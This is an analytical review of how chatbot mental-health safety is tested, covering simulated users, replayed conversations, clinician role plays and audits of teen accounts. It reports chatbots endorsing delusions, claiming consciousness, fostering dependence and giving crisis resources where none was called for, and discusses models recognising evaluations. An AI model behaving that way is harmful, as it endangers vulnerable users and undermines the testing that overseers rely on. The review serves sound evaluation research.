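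Clinicians who read whole conversations in the study by Bentley and colleagues were less impressed, rating the simulated users' way of communicating 2.9 out of 5 on average. The average was 2.5 when Claude Opus 4.1 simulated the user and 3.2 when Gemini 3 did. The clinicians' main complaint was repetition, which a reader of single messages would not notice. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said, which seems to help.

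In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial thinking. After ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged one simulated user to get help, the user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, all while continuing to chat. ChatGPT went along with the story. Kirgis and colleagues present this as a weakness of the chatbot, but the simulated user also didn't behave much like a real patient.

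Simulated users do not always follow their instructions. In VERA-MH's validation, clinicians' ratings of the simulated users' suicide risk matched the instructed level 72% of the time, and most mismatches were users who seemed less at risk than intended. Ratings of how openly users disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the instructions only 37% of the time. Risk is hardest to recognise in reticent users, so a simulated user who is frank when instructed to be guarded gives the chatbot an easier test than its developer realises.

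The simulated users also represent a narrow range of people. Three psychiatrists wrote SIM-VAIL's 30 profiles, and mostly one language model played them. A reviewer noted that people with the same condition express it differently depending on their gender, ethnicity and education, among other things. Weilnhammer and colleagues agreed, and now describe their results as a "risk floor". That description is accurate if it means that chatbots have at least these kinds of weakness, but the results don't establish a minimum failure rate, because most real users aren't trying to make the chatbot fail. The version of VERA-MH that Bentley and colleagues validated had only ten profiles, none of them under 18.

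Transluce made the most direct attempt to make simulated users realistic, using usage data from OpenAI and Anthropic, though Axios reports that the companies sent only patterns, not the conversations themselves. Transluce also used human labelling to check its simulated users and judges, and more than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviours it scored. Usage patterns should make simulated users write more like real ones, but it is harder to learn from patterns how real users react. Many of Transluce's simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so its percentages do not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

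To support their method, Weilnhammer and colleagues cite studies in which language models, given detailed information about real people, predicted those people's survey answers and behaviour. But they gave their own simulated users symptoms and aims, with no information about any particular patient, and they say the results are not "empirically calibrated digital twins". Kuhlmeier (2026) uses artificial users more modestly, to test a chatbot that helps people plan rewarding activities. The paper treats the results as a list of things to improve before trying the chatbot on humans.

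The choice of model to play the user can also change the result. When GPT-5 replaced the Claude models as SIM-VAIL's simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose by nearly half of its original two-point lead over the next-best chatbot. Because both roles changed at once, we can't tell how much of the increase came from a more effective simulated user and how much from a stricter judge.

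### Does risk really rise over a conversation?

SIM-VAIL's scores for concerning behaviour rose from turn to turn. This rise may be due to pressure from the simulated user rather than the length of the conversation, because the simulated user had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure and could have pushed harder each time the chatbot resisted.

The experiments with rewritten messages suggest that this pressure matters a lot. Relative to the variation between conversations, a calmer message from the user improved the chatbot's next reply about four times as much as a safer earlier reply did. The comparison is rough because the safer reply's effect had to pass through another user message before it could reach the score.

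The safer reply also seems to have changed the simulated user. In exploratory analyses that Weilnhammer and colleagues described to the reviewers, the user became slightly less forceful, by 0.12 points, and appeared much more challenged by what the chatbot had said, by 3.25 points. They caution that the user's behaviour is hard to interpret because their simulated user is "optimized to keep pressing", and add that a proper answer would need realistic simulated users and a validated way to score their behaviour. So there is good evidence that the user's messages affect the chatbot, but only tentative evidence that the chatbot's replies affect the user, which is the effect that would harm someone.

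The rule that ended a conversation at the first failure is probably a smaller problem. Continuing the shortened conversations to ten turns changed the scores only slightly (see the previous section). The simulated users also seem to have stopped for other reasons. They ended all but 44 of the 810 conversations early, so they must have ended at least 46 of the 90 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 early, even though that chatbot almost never failed.

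However, the continued conversations used the same simulated user with the same instructions. They show that chatbots rarely recover while the user keeps pressing them. A real user might get bored, change the subject or go to bed, and the chatbot might then recover. The rising curve is therefore best understood as a measure of how well a chatbot withstands pressure. This is worth measuring because some users do persist. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, asked ChatGPT for a suicide note three times.

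### The developer interface and the app

Most of these tests use the model through the developer interface (API), so they omit what the app adds, such as safety filters, crisis banners and memory of earlier chats. The app might therefore be safer than the tested model.

Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 opening prompts through ChatGPT's website and the API, using both GPT-4o and GPT-5, for a total of 56 conversations. On the website, research assistants copied in a simulated user's messages by hand, one at a time, for 20 turns. For the API, they used versions that OpenAI provides specifically so that researchers can evaluate the models in the app.

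GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app, though the difference was smaller. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results.

Fourteen conversations per condition is a small sample, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours. But Kirgis and colleagues' main results held with either grader's scores, and also with GPT-5's.

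Transluce tested newer models with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the compatible conclusion that the apps were not generally safer than the API, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This undermines a common defence of bad API results, that the real product has additional safeguards. Results for a particular model may still differ between the app and the API.

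The API version can also change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with August results from another benchmark, which used the same prompts and nominally the same version. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October. A test result therefore needs a date and, if possible, a fixed version of the model, because a company could otherwise pass a test one month and offer the public a model that behaves quite differently the next.

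Memory remains largely untested. SIM-VAIL started every conversation afresh, and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing another. This makes the experiments better controlled but less realistic. Memory could make a chatbot safer, for example if it remembered that a user asking about medication had talked about suicide last week. It could also make a chatbot treat a delusion the user expressed last week as an established fact. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory contributes to delusions, but their study could not test this.

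Outside researchers can justify using the API, because testing an app by hand is slow and companies rarely offer an automated way to do it. These obstacles don't apply to the developer, which can run the complete product, including memory and filters, before release.

### Harm that builds up

Much of the psychological harm would show up only across many replies. A judge that is given each exchange separately would score the first reassurance someone with OCD receives the same as the twentieth that evening, although by then the reassurance has become part of the compulsion.

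SIM-VAIL's judge scored each turn without seeing the preceding messages. When a reviewer asked about including them, Weilnhammer and colleagues replied that rescoring every turn would cost too much. They did have a judge score each conversation as a whole, and those scores correlated at 0.87 with the average of the turn-by-turn scores. Context therefore seems to have made little difference, but ten turns may be too few for repetition to cause harm.

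Averages can also hide when in a conversation a chatbot does something. In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help at similar overall rates, but GPT-4o did so mostly early, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often as the conversation went on. A test that stopped after five turns would have favoured GPT-4o, although GPT-5's timing is probably better for a user whose delusions are growing.

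Even 20 turns is short. One SIM-VAIL reviewer noted that in recent tragedies some users had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of someone who returns several times in one day, for a couple of hours each time. By the last session the user may be exhausted, and what matters is whether the chatbot is then more or less likely to suggest help.

Short tests are still useful for finding failures, such as a chatbot endorsing a delusion on the second turn. But passing a short test is doubtful evidence that a chatbot is safe in long use. A developer could check whether short tests are enough by running a sample of the same simulated users for 10, 100 and 500 turns. The short test is a reasonable substitute for longer ones if the same versions of the chatbot do well at every length, but not if their ranking changes. Simulated users may themselves become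 less realistic in longer conversations, so the developer would have to check them too.

### Models that notice the test

A chatbot that recognised a test could behave better than it would with a real person. Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for conversations in which the chatbot recognised that it was part of an automated audit and found none.

This is only mildly reassuring. The judge could check the transcript for signs that a model had recognized the test, but a model might respond to cues that it is being tested without mentioning them. Newer models may also be better at spotting a test than the nine in SIM-VAIL. If clinicians can tell that a simulated user repeats itself or writes oddly, a language model may be able to as well.

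Publishing test materials adds to the problem. SIM-VAIL's transcripts and VERA-MH's personas are public, and Transluce released more than 50,000 conversations. Other researchers can use this material to check the work, but it can also end up in the training data of future models. A developer could mix simulated conversations with real ones, with the users' consent, and check whether a model can tell them apart. If it can, a good score on the simulated ones is weaker evidence of how it behaves with real users.

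### From scores to outcomes

A test with a perfect judge and perfectly realistic simulated users would still measure only the model's behaviour. None of the evaluations described here followed real users to see whether people using higher-scoring chatbots fared better. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know whether VERA-MH's results generalise to real conversations and user outcomes. Weilnhammer and colleagues improved SIM-VAIL considerably in response to *Nature Medicine*'s reviewers, but the doctors and extra judges they added could only rate transcripts.

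Little evidence from elsewhere fills the gap. Chatbot sycophancy is one of the behaviours these tests score most often, but the review by Diel and colleagues, cited in the SmarterArticles blog essay *The Unproven Cure* (2026), found that its effects on users remain unclear.

A company could test whether benchmark scores predict effects on users when it is about to replace a model with one that scores much better. It would give the new model to a randomly chosen half of its users a month early. If the benchmark predicts such effects, the two groups should differ in loneliness, sleep or help-seeking by the end of the month. Suicide would be far too rare to compare this way. Comparing the users of different chatbots would not establish the link, because lonely people may choose the lower-scoring ones.

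The result could also contradict the benchmark score. A chatbot that mentions a therapist in every reply might score very well, but some users might tire of it and switch to one with fewer safeguards. A study that followed only the people who stayed would miss them.

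## Can recorded conversations from real users predict how a new model will behave?

A developer with a chatbot already on the market can use records of what real people wrote to the previous version instead of relying on simulated users. In the replay method, a tester takes a recorded conversation, cuts it off just after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. A judge, usually automated, then scores that reply.

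The tester can have the new model answer every message the user sent. Suppose a man sends a chatbot ten messages claiming he has decoded a signal from space. The new model answers his first message, and the tester scores the answer and discards it. Next, the new model receives his first message, the old model's answer and his second message. The conversation yields ten scores, but the new model's replies never influence what the man writes next.

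### Replaying conversations that went badly

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed the conversations of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. Most of the team works at Stanford. OpenAI and Google, two of the companies whose models they tested, helped fund the work.

The test contains 589 excerpts and 12,591 messages. The researchers selected excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had displayed at least one of 16 behaviours. These include endorsing a delusion, professing romantic interest and claiming to be sentient. Two of the 16, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are desirable.

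The automated judge, GPT-5.1, read each new reply along with the earlier messages and rated from 0 to 10 how clearly the reply showed the behaviour. A cutoff turned each rating into a yes or no. On messages that people had already labelled, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human majority 79.8% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only moderate at 0.51, so small differences between models are weak evidence that the models behave differently.

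Moore and colleagues tested 16 models from five developers, and many of the differences between models were large. For three of the behaviours, the table gives the share of replies that showed each one, measured on the excerpts chosen for that behaviour.

| | Endorses a delusion | Professes romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
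| GPT-4o, replayed | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

All 16 models endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had. They included GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, so the lower rates are not by themselves evidence of progress. Part of the drop comes from the researchers choosing excerpts in which the chatbot had endorsed delusions. A model that does this only some of the time will usually do it less often when those excerpts are replayed. The rest may come from things the replay left out, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, or from differences between versions of GPT-4o.

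The replayed GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline than the original conversations. GPT-5.4 is a great improvement on it, but Grok 4.20 endorses delusions far more often than GPT-4o, which was released in 2024.

Newer and larger models did not always do better than older and smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or claimed a special bond in 27.0% of the relevant replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions or professed love, but it was the worst model at discouraging self-harm.

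The most important result for test design is that short tests can make a model look safer than it is in long conversations. Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to several hundred earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of the effect of length could have come from the new model imitating the old model's bad replies, so the researchers adjusted for how often those replies had shown the same behaviour. After the adjustment, each extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6.

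The excerpts on discouraging self-harm come from only six people, so that increase could be quite different in another group. The main comparisons between models are more reliable, because their direction stayed the same no matter which of the 18 participants the researchers left out.

### Forecasting rates from ordinary conversations

DelusionEval measures what a model does in a conversation that is already going wrong. It cannot show how often conversations go wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose bad ones. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, starts from a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations instead.

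In the method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the candidate model writes the next reply in each sampled conversation. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and automated judges count 20 known kinds. The resulting rates are used to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. The same judges then score real conversations with the released model so that the company can check the forecast.

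Three of the 20 behaviours are psychological. "Emotional reliance" means encouraging harmful dependency or exclusivity, "mental health" means reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "self-harm" means giving unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. The table compares the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 with its observed rates and with those of GPT-5.2, which produced the conversations used for the forecasts. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

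| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three rows, the old rate was a more accurate prediction of the new rate than the forecast was. The errors for mental health and self-harm could be due to chance, since 3.1 per 100,000 is only about six replies in a sample of 200,000. The error for emotional reliance is too large for chance to explain. The forecast implied a slight improvement, but the rate rose to two and a half times its previous level.

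Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were again no more accurate on average than reusing GPT-5.2's rates. But they were more accurate than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but they cannot tell in advance which behaviours will change that much.

The method looks better when compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Among large changes that both methods could predict across three releases, Deployment Simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI evaluated its own method, but it published the failures along with the successes.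 The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also blind. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before the release and revised it afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the users' messages were the same, any difference from the real rates could only come from the test setup or chance. The setup caused most of the largest errors. Developers can fix this problem, which resembles the gap that Kirgis and colleagues found between ChatGPT's app and its developer interface.

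Even a perfect forecast would have two weaknesses. The same automated judge produces both the predicted and the observed rate, so if it misses subtle encouragement of dependence, the forecast will still look accurate. A rate per reply also doesn't show whether the same people are affected repeatedly. Thirty-two replies in 100,000 could mean one odd remark to each of many people or a nightly pattern for a few.

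Replay largely solves the problem of models recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, it classified 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%. Those evaluations mostly involved coding, mathematics and attempts to provoke scheming, so simulated patients might be harder to recognise as tests. DelusionEval could be easier to recognise than ordinary replay because its anonymisation software sometimes inserted full names with professional titles into casual chats.

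### Can public conversations replace private ones?

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's conversations, so they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models and compared the results with the real rates after release.

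Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for a rough comparison, but a developer could not base a non-inferiority test on them, because the typical error is larger than a real doubling of a harmful behaviour.

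The averages also cover all kinds of misbehaviour, and WildChat is probably worse at predicting psychological effects. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Dependence can hardly develop in two messages, and people who know that strangers will read their chats may not mention suicidal thoughts.

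Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge decide whether the model is lying. This disadvantage matters less for the psychological categories, because OpenAI's judges did not use that reasoning to assess them.

### One company's benchmarks beside its real conversations

Few companies have published benchmark results alongside an audit of what their users experienced. *Beyond Simulations* does so for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the study's six authors, including the corresponding author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The company has a large financial stake in the result. Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025) puts its funding at $93 million.

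The study ran Ash and several GPT-5 models on four published test sets. Two were too easy to distinguish the models, since every model gave safe answers at least 98.9% of the time. On a third, an automated judge rated 0.4% of Ash's replies to prompts about self-harm and suicide as harmful, compared with 29% of GPT-5.2's. When the tester added that the request was for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 10%.

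The last set contained 30 questions about suicide, ranging from harmless to dangerous. Ash answered 11% of them directly and GPT-5.2 answered 60%. But Ash answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated least risky, such as requests for national statistics, so some of its apparent safety comes from avoiding the subject.

For the audit, the researchers sampled 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. An automated judge flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. A separate safety classifier, which shows the user a banner with crisis resources, had already flagged 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the rest and found a real risk in 80. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of those, leaving three failures, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent.

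The study reports that failure rates on the test sets were "far higher than in real-world deployment". They were higher, but the two sets of rates measure different things. On the test sets, a failure was a harmful or overly direct reply from the bare model, and most prompts were about dangerous subjects. In the audit, a failure was a missing crisis resource in the complete product, and most of the 20,000 conversations had nothing to do with self-harm. If Ash had shown the banner and then written something cruel, the audit would have counted it as a success. A fair comparison would have used the same definition of a harmful reply for both.

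Three is also a minimum, as the study acknowledges, because nobody read the conversations that neither the judge nor the classifier flagged. Reviewing a random sample of these would have shown whether many more cases had been missed.

The individual cases are more informative than the rates. One user had invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge, something a test writer would be unlikely to think of. The classifier missed later messages written in the code, but Ash interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. In one of the three failures, the user received no hotline number but later thanked Ash for helping the urge to pass, so even a correctly counted failure may not have harmed the user.

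### When the user cannot respond to the new model

In a replay, every user message after the first was written in reply to a different chatbot. If the old model told a man who reported a signal from space that he was a genius, his next message may be about whom to tell first. A new model that would have expressed doubt at the start must then continue a conversation it might have prevented. Replay can therefore make a cautious model look worse than it would be in practice.

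Replaying recorded conversations can make a seductive model look better than it is. Suppose a new model is slightly warmer than the old one, and users respond by confiding more, which draws still warmer replies. A replay would capture only the initial difference in warmth. This may be one reason OpenAI's forecast for emotional reliance was so low, although the published results do not establish it.

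Williams and colleagues estimated the size of this problem by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. The rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is fairly reassuring for two closely related models, but a new model with a very different personality could change users' behaviour more. In their preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though an average over 20 behaviours could hide an improvement for dependence.

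New features are harder to test this way because no recorded conversation includes them. Using the most recent data helps with gradual changes in how people use a chatbot, but not with the launch of a voice mode or a romantic persona. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the agent's tools, using the original files and records. DelusionEval doesn't include memory, but a developer could try something similar by reconstructing what the chatbot would have remembered about each user.

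### Whose conversations researchers can use

People who report harm differ from those who never noticed any and from those who died. Moore and colleagues' 18 participants also contributed unequally, from 3 excerpts to 99. Random sampling avoids this bias but introduces a smaller one. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it left out Temporary Chats, which someone might choose because the subject is shameful. Random samples can estimate how common a behaviour is, and reported cases can show what happens in the worst conversations, so the two approaches work best together.

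Privacy is the main reason outsiders have so few recorded conversations to work with. Researchers can remove names from a 20-message excerpt because several people can check it by hand. Moore and colleagues could not do this reliably for the longer histories, so they kept those private, and other researchers cannot rerun the experiment on conversation length. Even the short excerpts are available only under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026), which permits non-commercial scientific research and forbids attempts to identify anyone. A company would probably need separate permission to use them in deciding whether to release a product.

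Transluce's use of anonymised usage patterns is one way around the problem. Another, suggested by Williams and colleagues, is for companies to publish their forecasts before a release and the observed rates afterwards. Outsiders could then check the accuracy of a company's forecasts without reading anyone's conversations, although they would still have to trust its counts.

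## What does testing by clinicians add?

Simulated users and replays can find only the failures somebody has told the judge to look for. A clinician who reads or takes part in a conversation may notice a failure that nobody thought to list.

A company that calls its chatbot "clinician-tested" could mean any of four things. Clinicians may have written the rubric, which lets an automated judge score thousands of conversations. They may have graded transcripts, where they can spot something new but can't ask the chatbot a follow-up question. They may have played the patient, which lets them pursue a worrying reply. Or they may have tested the finished product through an ordinary account, which is the only way to find out whether, for example, an alert reaches a parent.

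### One long conversation, five models

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to someone who is becoming delusional. After consulting psychiatrists who had treated similar patients, a researcher played the user, a depressed and withdrawn man called Lee. In September 2025, Lee chatted with GPT-5 Instant in the ChatGPT app for 116 turns, moving from philosophical speculation to the conviction that reality was a computer simulation he could edit. By the end, the chatbot had adopted the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee log evidence for the simulation.

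The researchers then gave this transcript to five other models through the developer interface, as if each had written the chatbot's side, and added one new message from Lee. Each model answered 12 such messages with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. Four more messages made sense only with the full history. In one message Lee proposes stopping his medication, and in another, cutting off his family. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

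| | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change (risk was 1.65 with no history) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50 |

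A test using only opening messages would have understated the differences between models. GPT-4o's risk score was 0.44 points higher than GPT-5.2's with no conversation history and 1.46 points higher after 50 turns.

The improvement in GPT-5.2 seems to conflict with the replay study by Moore and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 behaved worse as the history grew. Both results could be right. Fifty alarming turns are much stronger evidence that Lee is ill than one odd message, but hundreds more may add little evidence and a lot of pressure to play along. Claude's slight decline after turn 50 fits this explanation but is too small to establish it. Lee's history also became more delusional as it got longer, so the effects of length and content can't be separated in Lee's case.

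An automated judge could have produced similar scores, but close reading also showed how the replies went wrong. For example, Gemini told Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, which would pass most checklists, but it said this was because they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. If Lee decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation, he would have no reason left to take them. Nicholls and colleagues call this "harm reduction within the frame". Claude occasionally did it too when it had the full history. Several of the most harmful replies contained no flattery, so a test for flattery would have missed them.

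The study has only one simulated user, Lee, and the researchers generated only one reply for nearly every combination of model, message and history. When they generated five more replies for two combinations, the results were mostly consistent. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing only five models and for letting the researcher adapt Lee's messages during the chat. It uses 15 models, 30 days and four evaluators, and reports four patterns of change over time. Testing more models is better, but adapting the messages matters less than it might seem, because all five models received the same transcript.

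### Clinicians who play the patient

Mpathic, a Seattle company, tests chatbots in conversations with trained psychologists. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 50 licensed clinicians designed its suicide benchmark of 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. Of the six models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. Newer models have since replaced both.

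All six did worse on a second benchmark, about eating disorders. People with these disorders may describe their symptoms as dieting, discipline or fitness, so the warning sign can be a pattern across several messages that each look harmless. Clinicians are well placed to write such conversations because they have heard many real ones.

Mpathic has a financial interest in these results because leading AI developers pay it to improve how their models handle high-risk conversations. It benefits when developers conclude that their models need more work, and it may be ranking its own customers. That doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent team should replicate them before anyone relies on the ranking.

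### Grading the therapy before patients receive it

If a chatbot offers treatment, its developer also needs to know whether it delivers the treatment properly. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* describes how Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues checked this before any patient used their chatbot. Behavioural activation treats depression by helping people plan rewarding activities and notice how these affect their mood. GPT-4o generated the messages of both the chatbot and 48 artificial users, who were based on cases used to train psychotherapists. Two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees scored the transcripts on a scale designed for human therapists.

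The chatbot averaged 4.03 out of 6, where 3 is satisfactory. It followed the treatment steps well but often showed poor judgement. For example, it accepted an evening nap as a rewarding activity without checking whether a nap was a good idea. When one user kept asking what to do if the plan didn't help, it answered each time and had trouble getting back to the plan.

The raters gave the safety of the chatbot's messages 5.9 out of 6, but this is almost no evidence of how it would handle a crisis. Some artificial users had suicidal thoughts in their descriptions, but none disclosed them, so the chatbot never had to use its crisis instructions. The users were also too easy. The raters, who learned only afterwards that the users were artificial, gave them 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. One rater said that real patients often start by saying they can't think of any activities.

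Kuhlmeier and colleagues therefore recommend adding scripts in which the user's hopelessness becomes explicitly suicidal, and deciding in advance how the chatbot should respond. Even without these scripts, the study was well worth the time, since each rater spent only an hour or two on it.

### Testing the product through a teenager's account

Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, tests finished products through accounts registered to young people. In 2025 it judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that good answers to single messages masked failures in longer chats.

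For *AI Mental Health Apps*, five researchers and evaluators tested five apps in more than 3,100 exchanges, and psychiatrists from Stanford reviewed the transcripts. Two of the apps, Alongside and Sonar, work through schools. When the researchers simulated a crisis in either one, a person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. But Alongside's system labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as no risk, so a counsellor checking the dashboard might have overlooked the disclosure. Wysa's consumer app let a teenager leave its suicide crisis pathway by denying the risk once. A test of the underlying model would have missed the labelling fault in Alongside and could not have shown whether anyone would phone a guardian.

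In October 2026, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, which became the group's most contested verdict. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18. The testers had tried ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, so they repeated the same prompts after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service.

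| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media emphasised that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted referrals. This is a serious weakness but hardly a new one, since the referral rate was 77% in the earlier round and 74% in the later one, a difference of about six prompts. The fall in hotline referrals is more worrying, especially because it extended to suicide and self-harm, where the rate fell from 88% to 77%. The new teen features may not be the cause, because OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

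The clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound. Some of the most useful findings concern how ChatGPT treated the user. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was in danger at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. In a conversation about worsening symptoms of psychosis, the app interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred. ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when another person posed the risk, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. It replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," when told that friends thought the user talked to it too much.

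### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputes the findings, especially those about parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. OpenAI responded that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked, and that many of the tests therefore ended too soon. Common Sense Media found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion.

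The group believes that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations, because only accounts with such a history produced any. But those accounts had also been linked to a parent for longer. One alert arrived only three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure, which fits the theory poorly. Separate results for the new accounts that had been linked for more than three hours would help test the theory.

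OpenAI also told Axios that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). That increase is consistent with the test, because more teenagers discussing suicide could raise the number of displays even if ChatGPT gave the hotline less often in response to any particular message. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to publish the share of cases warranting a hotline in which teenagers saw one.

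ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though the funding evidently did not lead to a favourable verdict in this case. A bigger problem is that teenagers were already using the product when the second round of tests began. OpenAI could have run the same tests before launch, and it would have known how long to wait for an alert.

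### What clinicians may miss

Clinicians learn from treating patients, but most people who use chatbots aren't patients. A psychologist inventing a difficult user will probably draw on the cases she knows best. Colleagues with similar training may choose similar cases and similar ways of challenging the chatbot, so 300 role plays could test a narrower range of situations than one would expect from so many. Clinicians would see little that resembles their patients in a man who asks for recipes every evening and stays to chat a little longer each week.

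Clinical habits can also be wrong for ordinary users. Someone who complains about a bad day at work doesn't usually want a risk assessment. Clinicians can catch this mistake if the test includes people who don't need help. Common Sense Media's experts judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27. Testers could get a wider range of views by recruiting teachers, parents and regular chatbot users alongside clinicians.

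Results from human testers are also hard to repeat. If a psychologist improvises one conversation with the old version of a chatbot and another with the new version, the second may go worse because the psychologist pushed harder. Fixed prompts avoid this problem but prevent the tester from following up. Clinicians' grades vary too, as the SIM-VAIL ratings showed. When another therapist regraded 18 of the behavioural activation sessions, the intraclass correlation was 0.55. Common Sense Media did not calculate agreement between its graders.

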